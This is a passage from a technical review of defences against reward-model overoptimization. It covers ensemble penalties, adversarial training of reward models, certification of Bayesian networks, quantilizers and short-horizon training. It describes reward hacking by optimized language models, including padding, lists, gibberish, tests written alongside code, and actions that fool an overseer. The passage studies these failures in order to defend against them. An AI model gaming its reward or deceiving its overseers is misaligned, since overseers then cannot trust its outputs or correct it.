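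$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight to the low scores. When $\beta$ is very large, any change costs too much and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, changes are free, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ is the worst case. In between, the formula expands to

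$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \cdots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores. This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, and it is exact if the scores are Gaussian.

For non-Gaussian scores, the variance penalty can be too large. With $\lambda = 1$, answer B gets −3.4, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.2. A variance estimated from five members also has a relative error of about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their formula does not show which rule works best. Like any other function of the members' scores, the formula cannot detect the shared error in answer C.

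Subtracting the variance is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a common Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which the probability that an answer is optimal grows exponentially with its reward, leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises an answer's score. The case for pessimism therefore rests on the expectation that a search will find the overrated answers.

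### Penalties that reduced overoptimization

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules on the gold-model test bed. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the language model had 1.4 billion. The proxies learned from pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. The five members of each ensemble used the same data and pretrained model, and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

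With best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules (mean, worst case and variance penalty) raised the final gold score above that of a typical single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules prevented it even at 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, these two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

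Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, optimising the mean multiplied the variance among members by about 2.5, while the variance penalty held the increase to about 20 percent. Optimising the mean alone thus leads towards answers that some members overrate and others do not, and the penalty mostly prevents this.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to get the same benefit with less computation by using five ensemble members that share one frozen model and differ only in their LoRA adapters. Such members tend to be too alike, so the training loss includes a term that encourages the adapters' weight matrices to point in different directions. With ordinary adapters, disagreement between members rose quickly early in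 the optimization and then hardly distinguished good answers from overoptimized ones, whereas with diverse adapters it rose steadily throughout. On a summarization task, optimizing the mean reward of the diverse ensemble still led to overoptimization. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean prevented this and produced a higher final gold score, despite a lower final proxy score.

The summarization result comes from four random seeds and a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and the gold model had relabelled the training data. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty may discourage good but unusual answers.

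### Failures that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models' accuracy on held-out data varied little, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when the models were used to choose the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, and they also scored one another's top picks too highly.

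An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore understates uncertainty. Win rates for the largest models on summarizing Reddit posts show the effect on quality. A selected summary wins if the evaluator, a still larger reward model, scores it above one from the unoptimized model.

| Reward model used for best-of-n | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% |
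| Five members, different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% |

The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than whether the members differed in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although subtracting the standard deviation worked slightly better for small models on the summarization task. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles it fell only when the members were the smallest size.

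Varying the pretraining seed did not remove the errors that all the ensemble members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs of language models after reinforcement learning with the pretraining ensemble. An assistant's answer was a list in about 8 percent of the human-rated training examples, but after optimisation about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer errors. Language models optimised against single members mostly showed the same patterns, so the members disagreed little about these outputs.

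The measured size of these failures also depended on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they had the language model PaLM 2 choose between answers than when they used the larger T5 reward model, which had been trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. PaLM 2 had not seen those data.

Earlier evidence had pointed to shared pretraining as a weakness. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model to judge summaries. They first used the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for people to label, but this worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error on every pair of summaries. The rank correlation between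 the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's averaged probabilities were still well calibrated, so its total uncertainty was sound even though its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was poor.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different sources of error. In Coste and colleagues' study, the language model itself wrote the answers that the proxies trained on, so the proxies began with good coverage of what they would later score. The label noise was random, so it contained no pattern that all the ensemble members could learn, and it created disagreement from the start that a penalty could use. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which contain patterns such as a slight taste for longer summaries. Each reward model learned the pattern, and the optimiser pushed it far beyond anything in the data. For their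 assistant task, a different and much larger model had written the training answers.

Gleave and Irving found that ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with error on ordinary summaries, but a penalty on disagreement could still be useful. The penalty has to catch only the few answers on which one member gives an extreme score, and it could do that well or badly despite the weak overall correlation. Their experiment did not include any optimisation that would settle this.

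### Tests up to 2026

Afrin and Shihab tested the combination rules on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which have verifiable answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and five judges from different sources scored them. The researchers fixed the rules and their settings before looking at the 120 test problems, 44 of which had at least one correct candidate. The mean of the five judges picked a correct solution 12 times, the worst case and the uncertainty penalty each did so 13 times, and the best single judge did so 9 times. The differences between the rules are well within chance. Averaged over all possible panels, going from one judge to five improved the selection by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It much more clearly reduced how far the scores overstated the chosen answer.

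The generator had only 360 million parameters and solved about 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so the result is weak evidence about strong models. But as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, averaging helped somewhat and the penalty added little further improvement.

Two other recent studies report clearer gains from penalties, under assumptions that favour this approach. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. They multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score, so that the language model can move freely only where the reward models agree. Across 80 training runs per method, the results varied less than with ordinary PPO. Their theory assumes that each reward is the truth plus independent noise that averages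 zero. In most of the experiments, another language model gave a range of scores and the researchers defined the midpoint as the truth, which rules out shared error. If all the reward models overrated an answer, the variance would be small and this method would restrain the language model less than ordinary training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when the members of an ensemble or a group of simulated annotators disagree. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds and simulated robots. It assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of the uncertainty, which may not hold for inputs optimized to have large errors and low estimated uncertainty.

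*Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 workshop paper, suggests that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on fixed preference data, with three strengths of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then optimised each version against the mean of three reward models. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

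This evidence is thin. The experiment has three settings and no error bars, and the KL penalty in the second stage rose with the one in the first, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The measure divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values (plus a tiny constant) and adds up the gap between the two ratios whenever the reward ratio is larger. In the run with the weakest first-stage penalty, the gap at times fell to about minus three million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The measure counts such negative gaps as zero. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the cautious model's answers, but they measured nearly the same variety in all three versions. The second stage also had no uncertainty penalty, so the result does not directly test whether such a penalty works.

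The most promising recent result comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which estimates uncertainty with one reward model instead of measuring disagreement within an ensemble. It trains a small second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The prediction is accurate for answers like those in training and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error serves as the uncertainty score. Because the score measures how unfamiliar an answer is, it can be high even where an ensemble would agree. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for a method of this kind after concluding that ensembles understate uncertainty far from the training data.

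Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model. With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell as the number of samples grew. The table gives accuracy at 512 samples. The second network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the other two tests, harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning puzzles, were outside its training data.

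| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers. On GSM8K the reward model adds less than one point to the penalty alone, and on the other two tests it makes the selection worse. Typical answers are a good choice when the language model is usually right, but a system that always prefers them will miss unusually good ones. The candidates were also random samples from an unmodified model, so the experiment does not test whether a language model trained against the penalised score could learn to write bad answers that look typical.

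Most of the language models in these studies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than current systems have. Larger reward models overoptimize less, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between models with the same pretraining seed and models with different seeds did not close as the models grew.

### Planning inside a learned simulator

Uncertainty penalties came to language models from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try out actions. One approach is to train a simulator on the records to predict the next state and reward for any action, then train the agent inside the simulator. Suppose the records describe patients who received moderate doses of a cancer drug. If the simulator wrongly extrapolates that higher doses shrink the tumour without further side effects, the agent will choose the highest dose it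 can.

Errors in a simulator also add up over time. If the agent reaches and stays in a situation that the simulator overrates by 0.1 per step, the total error with a discount factor of 0.99 is $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. An error that the uncertainty estimate misses is therefore worse in a simulator than in a reward model that scores each answer once.

In *MOPO* (2020), Tianhe Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of simulators and replace the predicted reward $\hat r$ for action $a$ in state $s$ with

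$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Each simulator predicts a range of next states, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation across the ensemble. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as the amount by which the simulator overrates each step, the agent's total penalised reward is a lower bound on what it would earn in reality. This applies the guarantee for a penalised choice to every step, under the same premise. Starting the simulated runs from recorded states also keeps the agent near the data. That restriction may account for much of the method's performance, because Yu and colleagues report that their starting method, which has no penalty, already did surprisingly well on fixed data.

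Later methods used the uncertainty differently. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which puts several of these algorithms into one framework, describes MOReL as similar to MOPO, except that it ends a simulated run when the ensemble members disagree too much. This amounts to selective prediction inside the simulator, and an agent can get past the stopping rule by finding errors on which the members agree.

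Some methods skip the simulator and train an ensemble to predict the long-run value of each action. In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour and colleagues identified a flaw in a common version of this approach. Each member learns by matching a target, which is the immediate reward plus an estimate of the value of what follows. Many algorithms compute one cautious target from the whole ensemble and give it to every member. This discards the members' separate estimates of the distant future at every update, and the supposedly cautious estimates can end up optimistic. Computing each member's target from its own network alone worked much better on hard navigation tasks. As with pretraining seeds in reward models, the benefit came from keeping the members independent.

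Learned simulators still cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that well-calibrated uncertainty and the right $\lambda$ should in theory allow only safe improvements on the recorded behaviour, but that in practice MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the records contain the expert's own actions. This is a remark about earlier experience, not a new measurement. One possible reason is that expert records cover a narrow range of actions, so the simulator has little data on what happens just outside that range. A small $\lambda$ then lets the agent exploit the simulator's errors, while a large one makes it avoid uncertain actions, including good ones. The right value can't be found directly from the records, because testing a new policy means trying it on real patients.

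## Defences beyond a threshold on the score

Thresholds and penalties don't change the model or correct its errors. Other defences retrain the model on inputs that fooled it, prove limits on how much its predictions can change when an input is perturbed, check its predictions against outside evidence, or restrict the search for optimized inputs. We first discuss how well detectors of attacked inputs can be expected to work.

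### What a good detector would imply

A classifier with an uncertainty threshold is a detector, because it may reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting attacked images is not much easier than labelling them correctly if computing time does not matter. Call a detector robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Given unlimited computing time, such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

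The classifier first runs the detector and returns its label unless the detector rejects the image. In that case, the classifier searches for any image within $\epsilon/2$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image. If an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is itself within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean one, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

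This classifier has to search all nearby images, which is intractable for a deep network, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that works well and runs fast. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still useful for checking published claims, because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence so far suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computing. A detector with 90 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90 percent at 4/255, when the best known classifier had about 79 percent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and later attacks broke many of these detectors.

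Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Both theorems concern small changes to real inputs, so they do not cover a nonsense image in an uncertainty hole or an agent that can search without a budget.

### Bayesian networks trained on attacks

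If detection is nearly as hard as classification, the obvious step is to make the classifier itself more robust. Adversarial training does this by attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the right labels for the altered images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined it with variational inference. They kept the usual penalty for straying from the prior, but scored the network on the worst version of each training image within a budget $\gamma$:

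$$\max_q\; -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \sum_i \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \gamma} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big]$$

A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. With adversarial training, the Bayesian network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.035 was 45.4 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for an ordinary adversarially trained network. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 0.01, the accuracies were 39.3 and 23.0 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one point.

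These tests used the attack that Zimmermann later strengthened by averaging the gradient over many draws of the weights. Liu and colleagues had judged the attack strong enough because raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 made little difference. On STL-10, at a budget of 0.035, the averaged attack lowered accuracy from 37.6 to 30.3 percent, about the same as the 30.6 percent of a better-tuned ordinary network. Training the Bayesian network on the averaged attack raised its accuracy to 31.2 percent, but the choice of settings could explain that lead. Problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from repeating the other two experiments, so the larger gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were not tested against the stronger attack.

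*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) tested attacks on the uncertainty scores of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The scores got worse but, unlike those of undefended models, did not break completely. The paper marks some values as potentially unreliable because gradient attacks can work badly on certain models. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that adversarial training protects the score to some degree, at least against small changes to the input.

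### A probability distribution over attacks

Adversarial training prepares for a single worst attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead treat the attack as one more unknown. They write $p(x' \mid x, w)$ for the probability that an attacker facing the network $w$ turns the clean input $x$ into $x'$. During training, the likelihood of each label becomes an average over attacks:

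$$r_w(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x, w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

The posterior is the prior multiplied by these averages. Putting all the probability on the worst attack and keeping only the best network under a flat prior gives ordinary adversarial training.

The same model can also work backwards when an input arrives. Given $x'$, it asks which clean inputs could have produced it. With $w_1, \dots, w_S$ sampled from the posterior and the training inputs $x_i$ standing in for all possible clean inputs, the prediction is

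$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{\sum_s \sum_i p(y \mid x_i, w_s)\, p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}{\sum_s \sum_i p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}$$

Each training image contributes to the prediction, with a weight equal to the probability that an attacker would have turned it into $x'$. This requires keeping the training data and knowing that probability. A formula for the probability exists for simple noise, but usually not for an attack that takes many steps, so most of the experiments use the training-time version.

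The table gives accuracy on MNIST for changes of Euclidean size 2.

| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attack with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Working backwards at test time | 89% | 83% | 81% |

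Adding random noise to the one-step training attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14 to 67 percent, with the same half-and-half mix of clean and attacked images. The designers of the learned attacker did not have to specify any attack in advance. Arce and colleagues also tested selective prediction on an equal mix of digits and clothing, keeping the half with the lowest predictive entropy. The attack lowered the entropy of the clothing and pushed the digits towards wrong labels and higher entropy. Networks trained on the mixture or against the learned attacker kept the highest accuracy at every attack strength. That test does not include misclassified digits with low entropy, which Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to find.

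A defence built on a model of the attacker can also fail badly against a different attack. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) trains a network against an attacker who picks changes at random, with a preference for harmful ones. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this network had 62.5 percent accuracy under that attack, compared with 55.8 percent for a network trained on FGSM. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, its accuracy was 19.0 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for the FGSM-trained network.

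### Bounds that hold for every attack

A proved bound does not depend on how good the tester's attack was, which avoids most of the errors that Feng and colleagues found in published evaluations. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties to prove. Let $T$ be the set of all altered versions of an input within the budget, and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is safe on the whole of $T$:

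$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f^w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in T\big)$$

Decision robustness requires only that the averaged prediction lead to an acceptable decision for every $x$ in $T$. Neither property implies the other. If each network fails at a different point of $T$, probabilistic robustness is zero, but the average may still give the right decision everywhere. If 60 percent of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0.01, probabilistic robustness can be 60 percent, but the average is only 0.31 and the decision is wrong.

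The method computes bounds by tracking intervals. It picks a box in weight space, meaning a range for each weight, and passes these ranges through the network together with the range of inputs in $T$. For instance, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and the signal it multiplies lies between −1 and 3, the product lies between −2 and 6. Layer by layer, this gives a range that contains the output of every network in the box on every input in $T$. If that range lies inside $S$, the whole box is safe, and the total posterior probability of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

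To bound the averaged prediction from below, the method finds the lowest probability of a class in each box, multiplies it by the box's posterior weight, and sums the results. If the boxes cover 95 percent of the posterior and the right class has a probability of at least 0.8 in all of them, its averaged probability is at least $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. A similar calculation with the highest values gives an upper bound, which is the useful one for an uncertainty score. Wicker and colleagues show a nonsense traffic sign for which no class can exceed a probability of 0.75 under any change of up to 2/255. A system that answers only above 0.75 would refuse every version altered within that limit.

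The bounds loosen quickly as networks grow. If the posterior has 471,000 independent Gaussian weights, a single box that holds even half of it must extend about 4.8 standard deviations either side of each weight's mean. These ranges multiply through the layers, and the method counts combinations of values that can never occur together, so a failed certificate does not mean that an attack exists.

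A network of about 5,000 parameters for avoiding aircraft collisions took under a second to verify. The largest network had 471,000 parameters and separated two classes of traffic sign in small colour images. Its certificates at 2/255 were useful only because of adversarial training. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had earlier obtained the first non-trivial certificates for Bayesian neural networks by building the worst case into the likelihood. All of these guarantees cover only the neighbourhood of one given input, so they do not help against an agent that can propose any input.

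### Reward models trained on their own failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, brought adversarial training to reward models. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change in brightness, so their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write bad answers that score well. It uses a target reward model $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$. The attacking model earns

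$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = \begin{cases} R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y) > T \\ R_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that an answer below $T$ always earns less than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the search favours answers that the second model rates very low over ones that both models like to different degrees.

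In a simulated test with a gold reward model, every attack on held-out prompts scored above average on the target model and nearly two standard deviations below average on the gold model. Ordinary overoptimization produced such answers 1.3 percent of the time. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three strong public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, and human judges confirmed 79 to 100 percent of the attacks. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly at best between models.

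They also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold score. On ordinary answers it was −0.05, which fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement is a poor predictor of error on typical summaries. On the answers that the attack found, it was −0.70. A penalty on disagreement therefore mostly adds noise when the answers are ordinary, and becomes informative only when disagreement is large. Some of the stronger correlation results from the setup, though. The answers that the attack found all score well with the target, so disagreement on them mostly reflects how low the second model's score is, and the second model learned from the gold model's labels.

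Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model by pairing each bad answer with a better-than-average ordinary one, adding about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models optimised against the repaired reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as those optimised against a standard one, though their peak quality was only slightly higher. They did at least as well as models trained with an ensemble penalty. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the bad answers resemble one another. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

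The attack does not find shared errors, and the objective shows why. Write each reward model's score as before, $R_j = q + c + u_j$, with true quality $q$, shared error $c$ and individual error $u_j$. Then

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

Since $\lambda$ is greater than 1, a large overestimate $c$ shared by both models lowers the attacker's reward, so the search moves away from such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss bad answers that every reward model rates highly. Taking $R_2$ from a different developer, as they did for the 27-billion-parameter model, helps only to the extent that the two models' errors differ.

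### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Detecting an error that all the members share requires information about quality beyond their scores. The most direct approach would be to search for answers on which the reward model and human judges disagree. Bukharin and colleagues consider this expensive, and attribute the idea to a 2016 paper that did not carry it out. Exact checkers are cheap, but they exist only for tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests.

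For everything else there are imperfect stand-ins, and Afrin and Shihab show how to use two of them to measure an ensemble's error, including the shared part. Let $A$ be the ensemble's score, and let the two stand-ins, which they call anchors, report $q + \eta_1$ and $q + \eta_2$, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are their own errors. Draw two answers $a$ and $a'$ to the same prompt. According to anchor $\ell$, the ensemble overrates $a$ relative to $a'$ by

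$$\Delta_\ell = \big[A(a) - q(a) - \eta_\ell(a)\big] - \big[A(a') - q(a') - \eta_\ell(a')\big]$$

Comparing two answers to one prompt removes any constant that the ensemble adds to all answers to that prompt. The anchors' errors cancel on average in the product $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ if they have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error. Half the average product over $m$ prompts then estimates the variance of the ensemble's error. Adding a margin for sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ gives an upper bound on this variance. The variance bound then gives a bound on how far a search can inflate the score.

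On 80 prompts from the GSM8K mathematics problems, the estimated variance was typically 0.017 and the margin was about 0.61. The bound was therefore valid but useless in all 855 settings tested, and shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. One anchor in that test was an exact answer check, which would have been enough by itself. In tasks without such a check, both anchors may share the ensemble's bias toward long answers, which then cancels from both differences, so the estimate misses it. The bound also covers only answers drawn in the same way as the sampled ones, which excludes answers from a language model trained against the ensemble.

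### Limiting the search

The remaining option is to accept that the score has errors and optimize it less, most simply by drawing fewer candidates. In the Gaussian example, going from 10,000 candidates to 100 reduces the expected overstatement by about a third, but it reduces the quality of the best available candidate by the same proportion. Drawing fewer candidates therefore helps only where further search would lower the true quality of the selected candidate.

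Jessica Taylor's quantilizer turns this into a guarantee. It needs a base distribution $P$ over actions that people already trust, such as the actions a person would take. The agent ranks actions by their score and samples from the top fraction $f$ of $P$, instead of taking the best. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed-form definition that also handles ties.) No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/f$, so for any harm that is never negative,

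$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{harm}]$$

This bound doesn't depend on an uncertainty score, so it holds even if every model in an ensemble makes the same error. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is catastrophic and the score ranks it first. A maximiser always takes it, while a quantilizer with $f = 0.01$ has a 1 percent chance of taking it on each choice and a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in 100 independent choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee, because it raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $n$.

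The KL penalty used in RLHF is weaker in this respect because it limits the average drift, not the drift on any particular answer. Moving 1 percent of the probability onto an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million chance gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08, yet makes that answer 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that samples from the top 90 percent has a slightly larger divergence, about 0.11, but makes no answer more than about 1.11 times as likely.

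Two newer methods restrict the language model in other ways. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use one reward model, whose last step multiplies an answer's embedding (its internal summary of the answer) by a list of weights. The preference data leave a range of plausible weights, and the method optimises for the worst weights in that range. If $g$ is the difference between the average embedding of the model's answers and that of a set of acceptable reference answers, the score to maximise, apart from the usual KL penalty, is

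$$\hat\phi \cdot g \;-\; b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the best estimate of the weights, $M$ summarises the embeddings in the preference data and $b$ sets the size of the range. The penalty is zero when the model's answers match the references on average, and it grows fastest in directions that the data hardly cover. Zhang and colleagues show that this penalty is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately, and report better dialogue and summaries in human-assisted evaluation. But because $g$ is an average, extreme answers in opposite directions can cancel. The penalty also depends on the answers only through their embeddings, so a bad answer whose embedding looks like a good one's gets no penalty.

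Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that KL penalties are too restrictive because they act on the probability of every word. Their reward model compresses each answer into a representation trained to keep only what predicts human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers were outliers in this representation compared with the original model's answers, so the method penalises distance from the original model's answers. Much of this evidence depends on GPT-4's judgment of which answers were hacked, so hacks that fooled GPT-4 would not be counted.

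All of these limits require a sound reference point. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could set its own quantilizing threshold as it learns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimisation to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, harmful or not. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead the agent plans, by training it to ignore outcomes beyond a short horizon and rely on an overseer's approval of each step. This has prevented multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including one that wrote both tests and code. However, an action that immediately fools the overseer would still be rewarded.
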